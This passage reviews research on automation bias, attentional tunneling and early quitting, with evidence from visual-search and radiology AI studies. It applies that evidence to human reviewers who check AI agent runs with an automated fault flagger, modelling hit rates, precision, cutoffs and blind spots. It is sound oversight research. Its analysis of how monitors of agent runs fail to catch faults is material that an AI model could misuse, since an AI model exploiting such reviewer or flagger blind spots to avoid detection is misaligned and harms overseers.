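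The arrow and the map, which both gave a location, worked better than the picture. But when the cue was wrong, the most effective cue also hurt performance the most, because people more often followed it without examining the object carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias. The paper cites a similar result from an earlier military experiment with cues that were right 85% of the time. An arrow in a head-worn display helped more than a handheld display when it was right, but hurt performance more when it pointed to something that wasn't a target.

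Timings from another experiment in the same laboratory suggest why a good arrow is risky. A correct arrow cut the average search from about 10 seconds to 5, while the map saved 4 seconds and the picture saved 1. Warden and colleagues calculate that people needed only 0.29 seconds to inspect and reject an object, but 4.6 seconds to confirm that they had the right one and respond. With an arrow, almost all of the remaining time therefore goes to confirming and responding. People who want to go faster can do little except shorten the confirmation, which is the only stage at which they can discover that the arrow is wrong.

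Accepting a wrong cue is a different error from tunneling. In an agent run, accepting a wrong cue would mean rejecting a sound step because it has a flag, and tunneling would mean overlooking a faulty step that has none. The 2023 experiment had a single target per trial, so it could measure only the acceptance of wrong cues.

Warden's dissertation tested both in three experiments: a still scene on a wide desktop display, a still scene in an augmented-reality headset, and a moving scene in virtual reality. As in the Illinois studies, participants looked for a routine target that was sometimes cued and a rarer, higher-priority target that never was. Cues helped participants find routine targets in all three experiments. Participants also followed wrong cues, slightly more often when two cues marked the same wrong place. Warden reports only a trend for misses of the high-priority target, and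 the comparison of tunneling across the experiments was exploratory.

A follow-up, *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025), used a headset and a scene 157 degrees wide, much wider than the headset could show at once. The analysis covers 35 people, who searched for bottles, cans, rocks and logs, and occasionally for something resembling a home-made bomb. Correct single cues cut search time by 4.1 seconds and errors by nearly 19 percentage points compared with no cue. In half of the experiment, 17% of the cues pointed to an empty spot while the target was somewhere else. People made more errors when this happened, even though an empty spot should be about the easiest kind of wrong cue to detect.

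Participants in this study could select both the routine object and the bomb before moving on, so the result didn't depend on which target they found first, a problem that complicates the 1998 result. This design would have been a good test of tunneling, but the paper doesn't separately report how often people found the bomb with and without cues. NUILab's *AR visual search and cognitive load*, an undated project update, describes tests of how the density and placement of cues affect search time and errors. A paper in preparation may provide more data.

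The evidence for automation bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for tunneling. The clearest demonstrations of tunneling are more than twenty years old and come from experiments with 16 participants. They also come from a small group of researchers, since Wickens co-authored or advised nearly all of the studies in this line. Newer studies still find the effect, but its size is uncertain, and a figure like 19 points should not be applied to agent runs.

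### Text that stays still

A still display evidently doesn't prevent attentional tunneling. The scenes in the 1998 experiment were still images, and people missed nearly half of the devices near tanks. Reviewers of a finished transcript may therefore tunnel too, even though they can go back to any step and, unlike pilots and soldiers, don't have to act before the scene changes. However, people in the experiment also had the side task with the moving bar, which most reviewers would not have.

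Trust and expectation should transfer better than capture to reviewing agent runs. Capture depends on how things look, and an incorrect if-statement looks much like a correct one whether or not there is a red badge nearby. But a reviewer reading text can still trust a flagger too much, or stop expecting more problems after finding one. If anything, a reviewer has more reason than the participants did to keep looking. In the experiment, a second target was present one time in seven, whereas the 200-step run has four faults, so finding one leaves three, though a reviewer seldom knows how many there are.

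The reviewer is worse off than the participants in two other ways. The participants knew what a nuclear device looked like and had practised finding one, while the most damaging fault in a run may be of a kind the reviewer has never seen. The device was also close to the cued target, where people's eyes were likely to pass over it, while an unflagged fault may be a hundred steps from the nearest flag, in a group the reviewer never opens. In an agent run, more of the loss would probably come from steps nobody opened than from faults somebody looked at and failed to notice.

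How much a missed fault matters also depends on the reviewer's job. A reviewer who only has to decide whether to accept the run can safely stop after finding one serious fault, because that is enough to reject it. The danger is greatest when the flagged fault is minor. Like a participant who reports the tank and misses the device, a reviewer may correct a flagged formatting error and then approve a run that still has a sample limit of 20.

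## Why a flag can end a search too early

A reviewer who quits early opens the flagged steps, deals with them, glances at a few others and approves the run. Without the flags, they would have kept reading. This differs from tunneling, in which the reviewer dwells on a flag.

### Two signs of early quitting

Experimenters learn most about when people quit searching from displays that contain no target, because finding a target is itself a reason to stop. The time someone takes to answer "nothing here" shows how long they were willing to search. If a conspicuous item makes people quit early, they should give that answer sooner when there is no target and miss more targets when there is one. Either result alone is ambiguous, because faster answers might only mean that people searched more efficiently, and extra misses might mean that the item made targets harder to recognize.

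Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*, found signs of early quitting in a simple task. Forty people looked for a vertical blue line among tilted ones. Half of the displays contained the target. Half also contained a large red line that was never the target, regardless of whether the target was present. With the red line on screen, people answered "absent" in 1.65 seconds on average, compared with 1.73 seconds without it, and they missed 6.5% of targets instead of 4.2%.

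On displays without a target, participants looked at the red line 16% of the time, compared with 45% for an ordinary line picked at random. Even on trials when they never looked at the red line, they missed 5.8% of targets. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that avoiding it used up working memory that people needed to guide their search. This failure differs from tunneling because a conspicuous mark can harm a search without holding people's gaze.

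When there was no target, people viewed about 6% less of the screen if a red line was present. Part of that gap came from the red line itself, because people looked at about as many of the other lines with or without it. Eye tracking also showed that people never looked at some of the targets they missed and looked at others without reporting them. The first kind of miss was about twice as common, and the red line increased both. In an agent run, the equivalents are a faulty step that the reviewer never opens and one that the reviewer reads and accepts.

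Telling people to be careful may not be enough. Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues (2023), in *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy*, found that such instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it.

### Cues that circle the target three times in four

Unlike the red line, a flag is sometimes worth looking at. Moher and colleagues tested whether people also stop searching early when the conspicuous mark is useful. They analysed data from 163 people who looked for a rotated T among rotated Ls. Each display had twelve letters on a grainy background that imitated breast tissue in a mammogram, and a third of the displays contained a T.

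One group saw no cues. For the other two groups, every display with a T also had a red circle around one letter. The circle was on the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. Half of the displays without a T also had a circle, always around an L. The experimenters told both cued groups only that the circle would sometimes mark the target.

| | 75% cues | 25% cues | No cues |
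|---|---|---|---|
| T found when the circle was on it | 89% | 84% | 63% |
| T found when the circle was on an L | 42% | 62% | 63% |
| T found, all displays with a T | 78% | 67% | 63% |
| Time to answer "absent", circle on an L | 3.28 s | 4.51 s | 4.45 s |
| Time to answer "absent", no circle | 3.53 s | 4.43 s | 4.38 s |

When the circle was on the wrong letter, people with the 75% cues found the T only 42% of the time, 21 percentage points less often than people who saw the same images without circles. They also answered "absent" more than a second sooner. People with the 25% cues showed neither effect, although they did use the circles, since they found a circled T faster and more often than people without cues did.

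The 75% group kept most of its time savings when no circle was on the screen. On target-absent displays, it was faster than the baseline by 1.17 seconds with a circle and 0.85 seconds without one. These people apparently settled into shorter searches for the whole session, and a circle shortened those searches a little more. If reviewers do the same, a good flagger could also shorten their reviews of runs in which it flags nothing.

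The 75% cues still improved detection overall. Out of every 100 targets, they circled 75, and people found about 20 more of those than they would have without cues. People found about 5 fewer of the other 25, which the cues missed and only the person could have caught.

The poorer cues did not cause this loss, but that is not a reason to prefer them, because they did not reliably raise the share of targets found. Counting the displays without a T, only 37.5% of the better cues' circles were on a target, so people can evidently begin to quit early even when most marks are wrong. The flagger in the 200-step run has the same 75% hit rate as those cues, but its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 23%.

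Some of this quitting was reasonable. Each display held at most one T, so a circle on an L changed the odds of finding a T elsewhere. Based on the trial counts, the chance fell from 33% to 20% with the 75% cues and rose to 43% with the 25% cues. When the experimenters asked how likely a target was elsewhere if the circle was on the wrong letter, the two groups gave roughly correct answers, averaging 23% and 37%. Moher and colleagues accept that people may have been responding sensibly to these odds, but point out that the 75% group would have lost little except time by continuing to search.

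Reviewers of agent runs don't have this justification, because a run can contain any number of faults. If the flagger judges each step separately, a false flag at step 30 is no evidence about step 140. In the 200-step example, a reviewer who has checked all 13 flags should still expect one fault among the unflagged steps, however many of the flags were false. A person used to tasks with a single answer may not reason this way.

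One limitation of the design is that, in the two groups with cues, a display without a circle never contained a T, so people could have learned to answer "absent" whenever there was no circle. Moher and colleagues argue that they didn't. The group with 75% cues guessed that 18% of such displays held a target, the group with 25% cues guessed 27%, and neither was more accurate on them than people without cues. But the 75% group answered faster on these displays, so some people in it may have partly noticed the pattern. That group's shorter searches throughout the session are therefore weaker evidence than the 21-point drop in accuracy, which comes from displays that all had a circle.

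Nearly all participants in the circle experiment took part online. *Errors in visual search* reports that participants in an online experiment missed more targets than those in a laboratory one, and gave up much earlier when there was no target. Testing online could therefore make all three groups in the circle experiment look hasty, but it would not by itself produce a difference between them.

### Simulated computer-aided detection

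The circles imitate computer-aided detection (CAD), in which software marks suspicious spots on a medical image. Moher and colleagues describe an earlier study, *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), which tracked people's eyes as they searched with a simulated CAD system. A red circle sometimes marked a target and sometimes something else. When it marked the wrong thing, people were more likely to miss a target elsewhere in the image. They also looked at less of the image when marks were present.

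That experiment did not find the faster responses that usually accompany early quitting. But it was not designed to look for them, and some images had several marks, which makes search times harder to interpret. The experiment is better evidence that marks narrow the area people examine than that they make people stop sooner. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer simulated cancers when the marks appeared only after a first, unaided search.

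### Radiologists and the lesions that AI does not mark

Search tasks with Ts and Ls are very different from expert work. The closest evidence from experts comes from studies of radiologists reading images where the AI's marks are sometimes missing or wrong.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammogram cases without AI, then reassessed them six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system. In the 14 cases where the AI had failed to mark the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

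The eye movements changed much less. On the unmarked cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers put less effort into the search. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, an error of judgment that a longer search would not prevent.

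Readers may also have missed more cancers partly because they became less willing to call any case suspicious in the second round. That would also reduce false alarms, which did fall. Of the normal mammograms that the AI marked, readers correctly judged 39% to be normal with AI and 21% without. A low score on a mark may reassure readers, too. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area there on their own, but only two did so with the AI's marks on screen.

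The drop may be a different size in the clinic. The researchers chose the 60 cases to include many AI errors, 28 in all, and the readers had little experience with such software. Experience could teach them to check the unmarked areas, or it could make them trust the AI more. Hall quotes an editorial that raises the second possibility as a concern.

Looking at less of an image does not always do harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists fixated on 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1% and spent longer on the lesions. Their overall accuracy improved, and their reading time did not reliably change. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is a fair description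 of the overall results. But these averages combine cancers that the AI marked with cancers it did not, so the radiologists could have improved on the marked cancers while missing more of the unmarked ones.

In a small study of chest X-rays, the marks had the opposite effect on search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 images with and without boxes that simulated an AI's output. When the box was right, the radiologists searched for 4.9 seconds longer than without boxes and looked at more of the lungs. Twelve other images had a lesion but no box, a case that the experiment with Ts and Ls left out. The first and third radiologists found slightly more of these lesions when the session included boxes, improving from 58% to 67% and from 42% to 58%. The second fell from 67% to 17%, or from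 eight lesions to two. This radiologist also agreed with the boxes most often, in 95% of all cases.

Three people are too few to show how common that response is, but their results show that an average can hide it. A team whose reviewers mostly check the unflagged steps may still have one who almost never does.

In two other studies from 2026, readers rarely added anything to what the AI reported. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* examined how doctors read video of the intestine from a camera that patients swallow. Doctors missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with AI and 211 without it. But the AI had boxed every lesion they recorded in the assisted reading, so they found none on their own. They had few chances to do so, since at most 18 lesions had no box, although doctors working without AI detected 86% of all lesions. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound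 interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding. They might have missed some of those findings without AI too, so the 70% does not measure how many misses the AI caused.

Experts don't always defer to the AI, either. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly marked. Marks usually help overall, though. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis, found that radiologists detected more lung nodules with AI, at least in controlled tests on old scans. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane discusses the result of Taib and colleagues alongside a study from the following week, in which AI brought general radiologists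 closer to breast specialists in detecting cancer.

The radiology evidence that readers miss unmarked lesions is stronger than the evidence that they miss them because they stop searching early. Some readers searched less, while others searched more.

### Finding one target and missing the next

Even a correct flag can lead a reader to miss something else. Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that finding one abnormality seemed to make them overlook another in the same image. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that people who find something feel satisfied and stop looking. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review the research since then in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, and use the second name because it is more neutral. They report that such misses may account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology. The effect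 also appears when students search for Ts among Ls.

Tests have given little support to the original theory that radiologists stop searching at the first abnormality they find. If they did, they should finish sooner when an image contains two abnormalities, since they would come across one of them earlier. In an early test with chest X-rays, they spent the same time on images with one abnormality as on images with two. A later study did find shorter searches, but its time limit cut off most of them. In laboratory tasks, people rarely stop immediately after the first target. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* concludes that the theory is wrong and that only its name is still in use.

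Stopping a search too soon explains some missed second targets. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who searched for less time after the first find were more likely to miss the second target, even after the researchers allowed for differences in sustained attention. In another, people who expected a second target searched for longer. But stopping too soon probably explains only a minority of these misses in radiology, where readers usually look at the abnormality they fail to report. One study found that readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In simpler laboratory displays, people look at about half of the targets they miss.

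Two other explanations have support. The first target may occupy working memory, leaving less capacity for the rest of the search, and people do miss fewer second targets when the first disappears from the screen once they find it. Finding one target also seems to prepare people to find similar ones. In a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 kinds of target, people missed fewer second targets when they resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical.

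### How a calculation can create the effect

Researchers usually measure subsequent search misses in a way that exaggerates them. They take the displays with two targets, A and B, keep those in which the person found B first, and calculate the share in which the person went on to find A. Then they compare this share with the detection rate for A when it is the only target. But this method excludes the displays in which the person found A first, all of which are successes for A.

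Suppose a person finds each target with probability p, finding one has no effect on finding the other, and either is equally likely to come first. The person finds both with probability p², and B comes first in half of those cases. They find only B with probability p(1 − p). Among the displays in which B came first, the share in which they also find A is

(p²/2) / (p²/2 + p(1 − p)) = p / (2 − p)

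With p at 80%, this comes to 67%, so the analysis would show a 13-point drop even for someone whose searches have no such effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, worked out the general correction. When they applied it to two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant in either. Adamo and colleagues report that the correction reduced a larger effect in another data set from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations, which is still large. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* describes two experiments with two targets that found no subsequent search misses.

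The effect is probably real, but smaller and less dependable than older papers suggest. Researchers who study how people review agent runs could make the same mistake if they count how often reviewers find a second fault after a first. It is safer to give some reviewers a run with one fault and others the same run with another fault added, then compare how often each group finds the original fault. Radiology researchers have used matched images in this way since the 1990s.

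### A run with several faults

The 200-step run has four faults, and the flagger marks three of them on average. If the reviewer opens the flagged steps and recognizes all three, they have found a fault in about one of every four steps they opened. Only one of the 187 unflagged steps contains a fault, so each further step is about 44 times less likely to contain one, and the search starts to feel unproductive. Three good findings may also seem like enough for one review.

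A remaining fault is harder to notice when the faults already found resemble each other but not it. A flagger tends to catch the kinds of fault it was built for, so an unflagged fault is probably of a different kind. A reviewer who has just found three failed commands will be alert for a fourth, but the last fault might be a scoring rule that discards partly correct answers, in a step that ran without any error. If the baggage experiments are a guide, the reviewer is less likely to see that fault after finding the others than before.

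Working memory may matter less in reviewing a run than it did in those experiments, because a reviewer can write a finding down and stop thinking about it, which participants in a ten-second search could not do. Or it may matter more, because a reviewer who finds a fault has to trace what it affected, decide whether the results still hold and perhaps rerun something before returning to the search at step 31. No one has measured how this interruption affects the rest of a review.

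In the experiment with circles, a person who found the T was right to stop, because there was never a second one. But agent runs vary in how many faults they contain, and a run with three known faults is probably one of the worse ones. If the flagger catches 75% of faults, it has probably missed about one in a run where it flagged three, and about two where it flagged six. A reviewer who has found several faults therefore has more reason to keep reading than one who has found none, unless those faults are enough to reject the run.

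## What the flagger's misses and false alarms do to the reviewer

How hard a reviewer searches depends partly on which kinds of errors the flagger has made before, because people respond differently to misses and false alarms. An overall figure such as "60% reliable" combines both kinds, so two flaggers with the same figure can affect a reviewer very differently.

### Two alarms, both right 60% of the time

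*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared two such aids. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range, a failure that occurred in 40 of 80 trials. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one of two imperfect alarms. The false-alarm group's alarm sounded on all 40 failures and on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The miss group's alarm never sounded falsely, but it caught only 8 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right on 48 of the 80 trials, and the experimenters told students which kind of error to expect.

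If compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (relaxing when there is none) are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Misses had the expected effect. People in the miss group answered a correct alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as people with the perfect alarm. When the alarm was silent, they watched the gauge themselves, which made their tracking somewhat worse, and they overlooked only 5% of the failures the alarm missed.

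False alarms reduced both. People in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to answer a correct alarm, while people with no alarm reported the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The false-alarm group also tracked the target worse when the alarm was silent, although it never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge during those periods. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) had reported a similar pattern in pilots' eye movements, but with too few participants for a firm conclusion.

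The false-alarm group still found 93% of the failures, compared with about 96% in the miss group. The larger problems were slower responses, worse tracking and false reports, since people accepted 35% of the false alarms. A reviewer of agent runs with these problems would spend time on sound steps and change work that was already right.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and so lower people's trust in the whole system. Alternatively, people may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm. That would have been sensible, because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, but looking early should have made them faster.

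### Are false alarms always worse?

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether the same asymmetry appears when an aid makes both errors. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue. Compliance with the red cues was the same whether the green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But when the red cues were right only 75% of the time, people did not rely on the green cues at all, even though these were right 90% of the time. Every trial had a visible cue and ended with feedback, so false alarms were no easier to notice than misses. The researchers suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and stop relying on an aid when they lose trust in it for any reason.

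Other results suggest that people react strongly to misses too. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a simulated chemical plant in which Gérard and Manzey varied how often alarms and silences were correct. Lowering the alarms' precision from 90% to 70% reduced the share that people followed without checking by about 25%. For silences, a drop from 98% correct to 93% had a similar effect. Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies found that people followed more alarms unchecked as precision rose, and accepted more silences unchecked as the share of correct silences (the negative predictive value) rose. The two slopes did not differ reliably. The analysis compared responses to alarms only with precision, and responses to silences only with negative predictive value, so it can't show whether false alarms also reduce reliance on silences.

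Misses in an agent run are unlikely to reduce reviewers' reliance on the flagger, because reviewers who sample unflagged steps will seldom find one. Faults are so rare that nearly every unflagged step is sound, even if the flagger catches nothing. Reviewers' trust will therefore depend mostly on the false alarms they open.

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore all alarms, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues that Schuler summarizes, people ignored many low-precision alarms when they couldn't check them, but far fewer when they could, even if checking took more effort. They went back to ignoring alarms when a second task became more demanding. Reviewers can always open a flagged step, so they are most likely to start ignoring flags when many other runs are waiting.

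False alarms can also make people accept more bad marks. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, asked 140 people to click on every tank in a series of landscapes, with no time limit. Some participants saw icons on every tank but also on some houses, while others saw icons only on tanks, with some tanks left unmarked. As false marks increased, people spent less time on each scene and clicked on more of the wrongly marked houses. They also missed more tanks than they did without icons, even though every tank was marked. Participants whose icons left some tanks unmarked never did worse than they did without icons, even when three tanks in four had no mark. The two groups still gave the icons similar trust ratings.

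At the lowest level of reliability in the false-alarm condition, 9 of 36 icons were on tanks, a precision of 25%, which is close to the flagger's 23% in the 200-step run. But those scenes contained only one tank on average, compared with four when the icons were always right, and having so few targets may itself have made people less thorough.

False alarms are often more disruptive than misses, especially when people have other work to do, but not always. Monfort and colleagues cite studies in which the two were similarly harmful. Schuler describes an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each.

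### The 70% threshold

Designers often cite 70% as the minimum reliability an aid needs. The figure comes from a 2007 synthesis in which Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of ±2. They then fitted a line to the scores, which crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Reliability here means the share of all events, with or without an alarm, that the aid classified correctly.

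Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, re-examined the figure for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to help controllers. They counted 16 studies in the synthesis (Schuler says 20) and excluded several, mostly because they did not directly compare a particular level of reliability with unaided work. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, because a large effect in a small study can fail a significance test and so score 0.

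Their own analysis of 34 comparisons from 12 studies put the crossover at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained about a quarter of the variation. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and without them there would be no crossover to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar simulated flying tasks, and one was the published version of the experiment with the joystick and gauge.

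Aids with similar reliability had very different effects. In one of the flying studies, people with an aid that was right 64% of the time did as much as 0.78 standard deviations worse than people without one. In a simple visual search, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about 3 standard deviations. In another search experiment, cues with a 75% hit rate and 23% precision, the same values as the flagger in the 200-step run, improved performance by between one and two standard deviations. The searchers had only one task, while the people in the flying studies were doing several at once. The same flagger may therefore help a reviewer who has one run to read but only distract a reviewer who is responsible for ten.

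Rein and colleagues also looked for thresholds in precision, hit rate and false-alarm rate. Precision and hit rate did not reliably predict whether an aid helped. False-alarm rate showed a weak trend, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme results.

The 70% figure is especially hard to apply to agent runs because it depends on how many correct silences count as successes. The aircraft tool passed the 65% mark when all of its correct silences counted and fell below it when none did. The flagger in the 200-step run is right about 95% of the time if every sound, unflagged step counts as a success, but only 22% if none does. A flagger with a 70% hit rate and a 30% false-alarm rate would be "70% reliable" by the usual measure, but on that run it would produce about 62 flags, of which fewer than 3 would be correct.

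### What the flagger and reviewer find together

A better way to judge a flagger is to work out how many faults the reviewer finds with its help. Let h be the hit rate, d1 the share of flagged faults that the reviewer detects and d0 the share of unflagged faults that the reviewer detects. The share of all faults detected is

D = h × d1 + (1 − h) × d0

*Does incorrect computer prompting affect human decision making?*, a study of mammography software, describes the probability that the human will fail as a crucial requirement for models of this kind. The experiment in which Moher and colleagues circled letters supplies both detection rates. With the cues that circled 75% of the targets, d1 was 89% and d0 was 42%, so

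D = 0.75 × 0.89 + 0.25 × 0.42 ≈ 0.77

People without cues found 63% of the targets. With the poorer cues, which circled 25% of the targets, people found 62% of the uncircled targets (d0) and about 67% of all targets (D). The better cues lowered d0 but raised D because they left fewer targets uncircled. A team that measured only D would see an improvement and might not notice that its reviewers had become much worse at finding what the flagger missed.

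The total can also fall below the unaided 63%, for example when a flagger's hit rate drops and reviewers keep trusting it. If d1 and d0 stay at 89% and 42%, the break-even hit rate is

h = (0.63 − 0.42) / (0.89 − 0.42) ≈ 0.45

If reviewers form their habits on coding runs, where the flagger catches 75% of faults, and don't adjust when they move to data-analysis runs, where it catches 25%, D falls to 54%. People in the experiment who had the poorer cues from the start searched more carefully and did better than that.

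Improving the flagger can also lower total detection. Raising the hit rate from 75% to 80% would do so if it made reviewers so confident that d0 fell from 42% to below 30%. Raising it to 90% could not, because the flagged faults alone would bring D to 80%. False alarms can also lower total detection by reducing compliance. With the hit rate at 75% and d0 at 42%, the flagger becomes worse than having none once reviewers detect fewer than 70% of flagged faults.

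*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways d0 can fall. People may search less because they have learned, correctly, that unmarked items are usually fine. They may also demand stronger evidence before they report something unmarked. For example, a reviewer might let a questionable scoring rule pass because the reviewer assumes the flagger would have caught a real problem. False alarms can also lower d0 by using up the time for reading other steps. None of this requires laziness or blind trust. In the same group's mammography research, software marks increased some readers' errors on some cases even when the readers said they distrusted the software.

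The comparison with 63% assumes that a reviewer working alone would find flagged and unflagged faults equally often. That was true in the experiment, which assigned the circles at random. A real flagger may mostly catch obvious faults that the reviewer would have found anyway, rather than the ones people tend to miss, and it would then add less than the formula suggests.

### When faults are rare

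The base rate determines how many false alarms reviewers open for each flagged fault, although the formula for D doesn't include it. When the 200-step run has one faulty step instead of four, precision drops from 23% to 7%, and the reviewer opens about 14 flagged steps for every fault among them instead of just over four.

The same flagger will therefore seem to get worse as agents make fewer mistakes. To keep its precision at 23% when faults drop from four per run to one, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.2%. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be below 0.4%, or less than one false flag per run.

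Many runs may have no faulty steps, but the flagger would still mark about ten steps in each, so the number of flags is a poor guide to whether a run is sound. Predicting how people respond when 7% or fewer of the flags are correct is partly guesswork, because the chemical-plant experiments didn't test precision below 10%.

### Moving the threshold

Many flaggers give each step a score and mark the steps above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more faults but produces more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for the flagger in the 200-step run, assuming that the scores of sound and faulty steps follow bell curves of equal width.

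| Cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags, 4 faults | Precision, 4 faults | Precision, 1 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| Middle | 75% | 5% | 13 | 23% | 7% |
| Loose | 90% | 15% | 33 | 11% | 3% |

If reviewers always found 89% of flagged faults and 42% of unflagged ones, they would find 65% of all faults with the strict cutoff, 77% with the middle one and 84% with the loose one. But at two minutes per step, opening all the flags takes more than an hour with the loose cutoff and eight minutes with the strict one. The loose cutoff would also lose its advantage over the middle one if the extra false alarms made reviewers so careless that they found less than 81% of flagged faults.

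Total detection with the strict cutoff might also be higher than 65%. Reviewers who know that the flagger misses half of all faults may search the remaining steps more carefully. If they found 62% of the unflagged faults, as people with the poorer cues did, total detection would be 75%. That is almost as high as with the middle cutoff, and reviewers would have nine fewer flags to open. The best cutoff therefore depends on how reviewers respond to it, which developers can't learn by testing the flagger alone.

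Letting reviewers set the cutoff themselves is risky. Monfort and colleagues warn that soldiers might choose a very sensitive setting because a missed target seems worse than a false alarm, and then miss more targets because of all the false alarms. Trust ratings in their experiment did not reflect the drop in performance, so users might not notice that the setting was hurting their performance.

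### Faults the flagger cannot see

The calculations so far treat misses as random, but a flagger may miss a whole class of faults. Suppose runs contain four equally common kinds of fault: failed commands, wrong file paths, invented citations and bad sampling decisions. One flagger has a 75% chance of catching each fault, whatever its kind. Another always catches the first three kinds and never catches bad sampling decisions. Both have a hit rate of 75%, and both give a D of 77% with the detection rates from the circle experiment.

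With random misses, reviewers find 77% of every kind of fault. With the blind spot, they find 89% of the first three kinds but only 42% of the bad sampling decisions, and they would find 63% of those without a flagger. The average across all faults doesn't show that the flagger made reviewers worse at catching bad sampling decisions.

This matters most when the faults in the blind spot are the serious ones. If a missed sampling error adds ten times as much loss as any other missed fault, the flagger with the blind spot raises the expected loss by about 27% over unaided review, even though reviewers find more faults in total. The flagger with random misses lowers it by about 39%. With these detection rates, the flagger with the blind spot raises the expected loss once a missed sampling error adds more than 3.7 times as much loss as another missed fault.

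Alberdi and colleagues raise the same concern about medicine, where an aid could reduce the risk for the average patient but increase it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. They say that the model in Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, allows for such differences between classes of cases, and that a tool meant to help can sometimes do harm overall. Ordinary evaluations can miss such harm. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, developed a way to detect it and applied the method to 50 readers' decisions on 180 mammograms.

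A lower cutoff doesn't help with a blind spot. If bad sampling decisions get the same scores as sound steps, the loose cutoff will flag 15% of both. Repetition doesn't help either, because when the same mistake occurs in five runs, a flagger with a blind spot will leave all five unmarked. A flagger with random misses will almost certainly mark at least one of them, and the reviewer can then look for the mistake in the other runs.

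One advantage of a known blind spot over random misses is that the reviewer can tell where to look. In the gauge experiment, people who knew that their alarm would miss failures caught 95% of the ones it missed. But they were watching a single gauge and knew exactly what a failure looked like. Knowing that the flagger never checks sampling decisions helps a reviewer much more than knowing only that it "sometimes misses things."

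## How accurate automatic flags on agent steps are

The flagger in the 200-step example marks 75% of faulty steps and 5% of sound ones. Published tests of real flaggers rarely report both rates, and they use different definitions of a faulty step.

### One run, several targets

Many tests look for the decisive error, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents count the films that two top-ten lists have in common. At step 12, one agent retrieves a ranking. The decisive error is at step 16, where another agent compares the lists and overlooks *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in that ranking, so step 19 gives the answer as five films instead of six.

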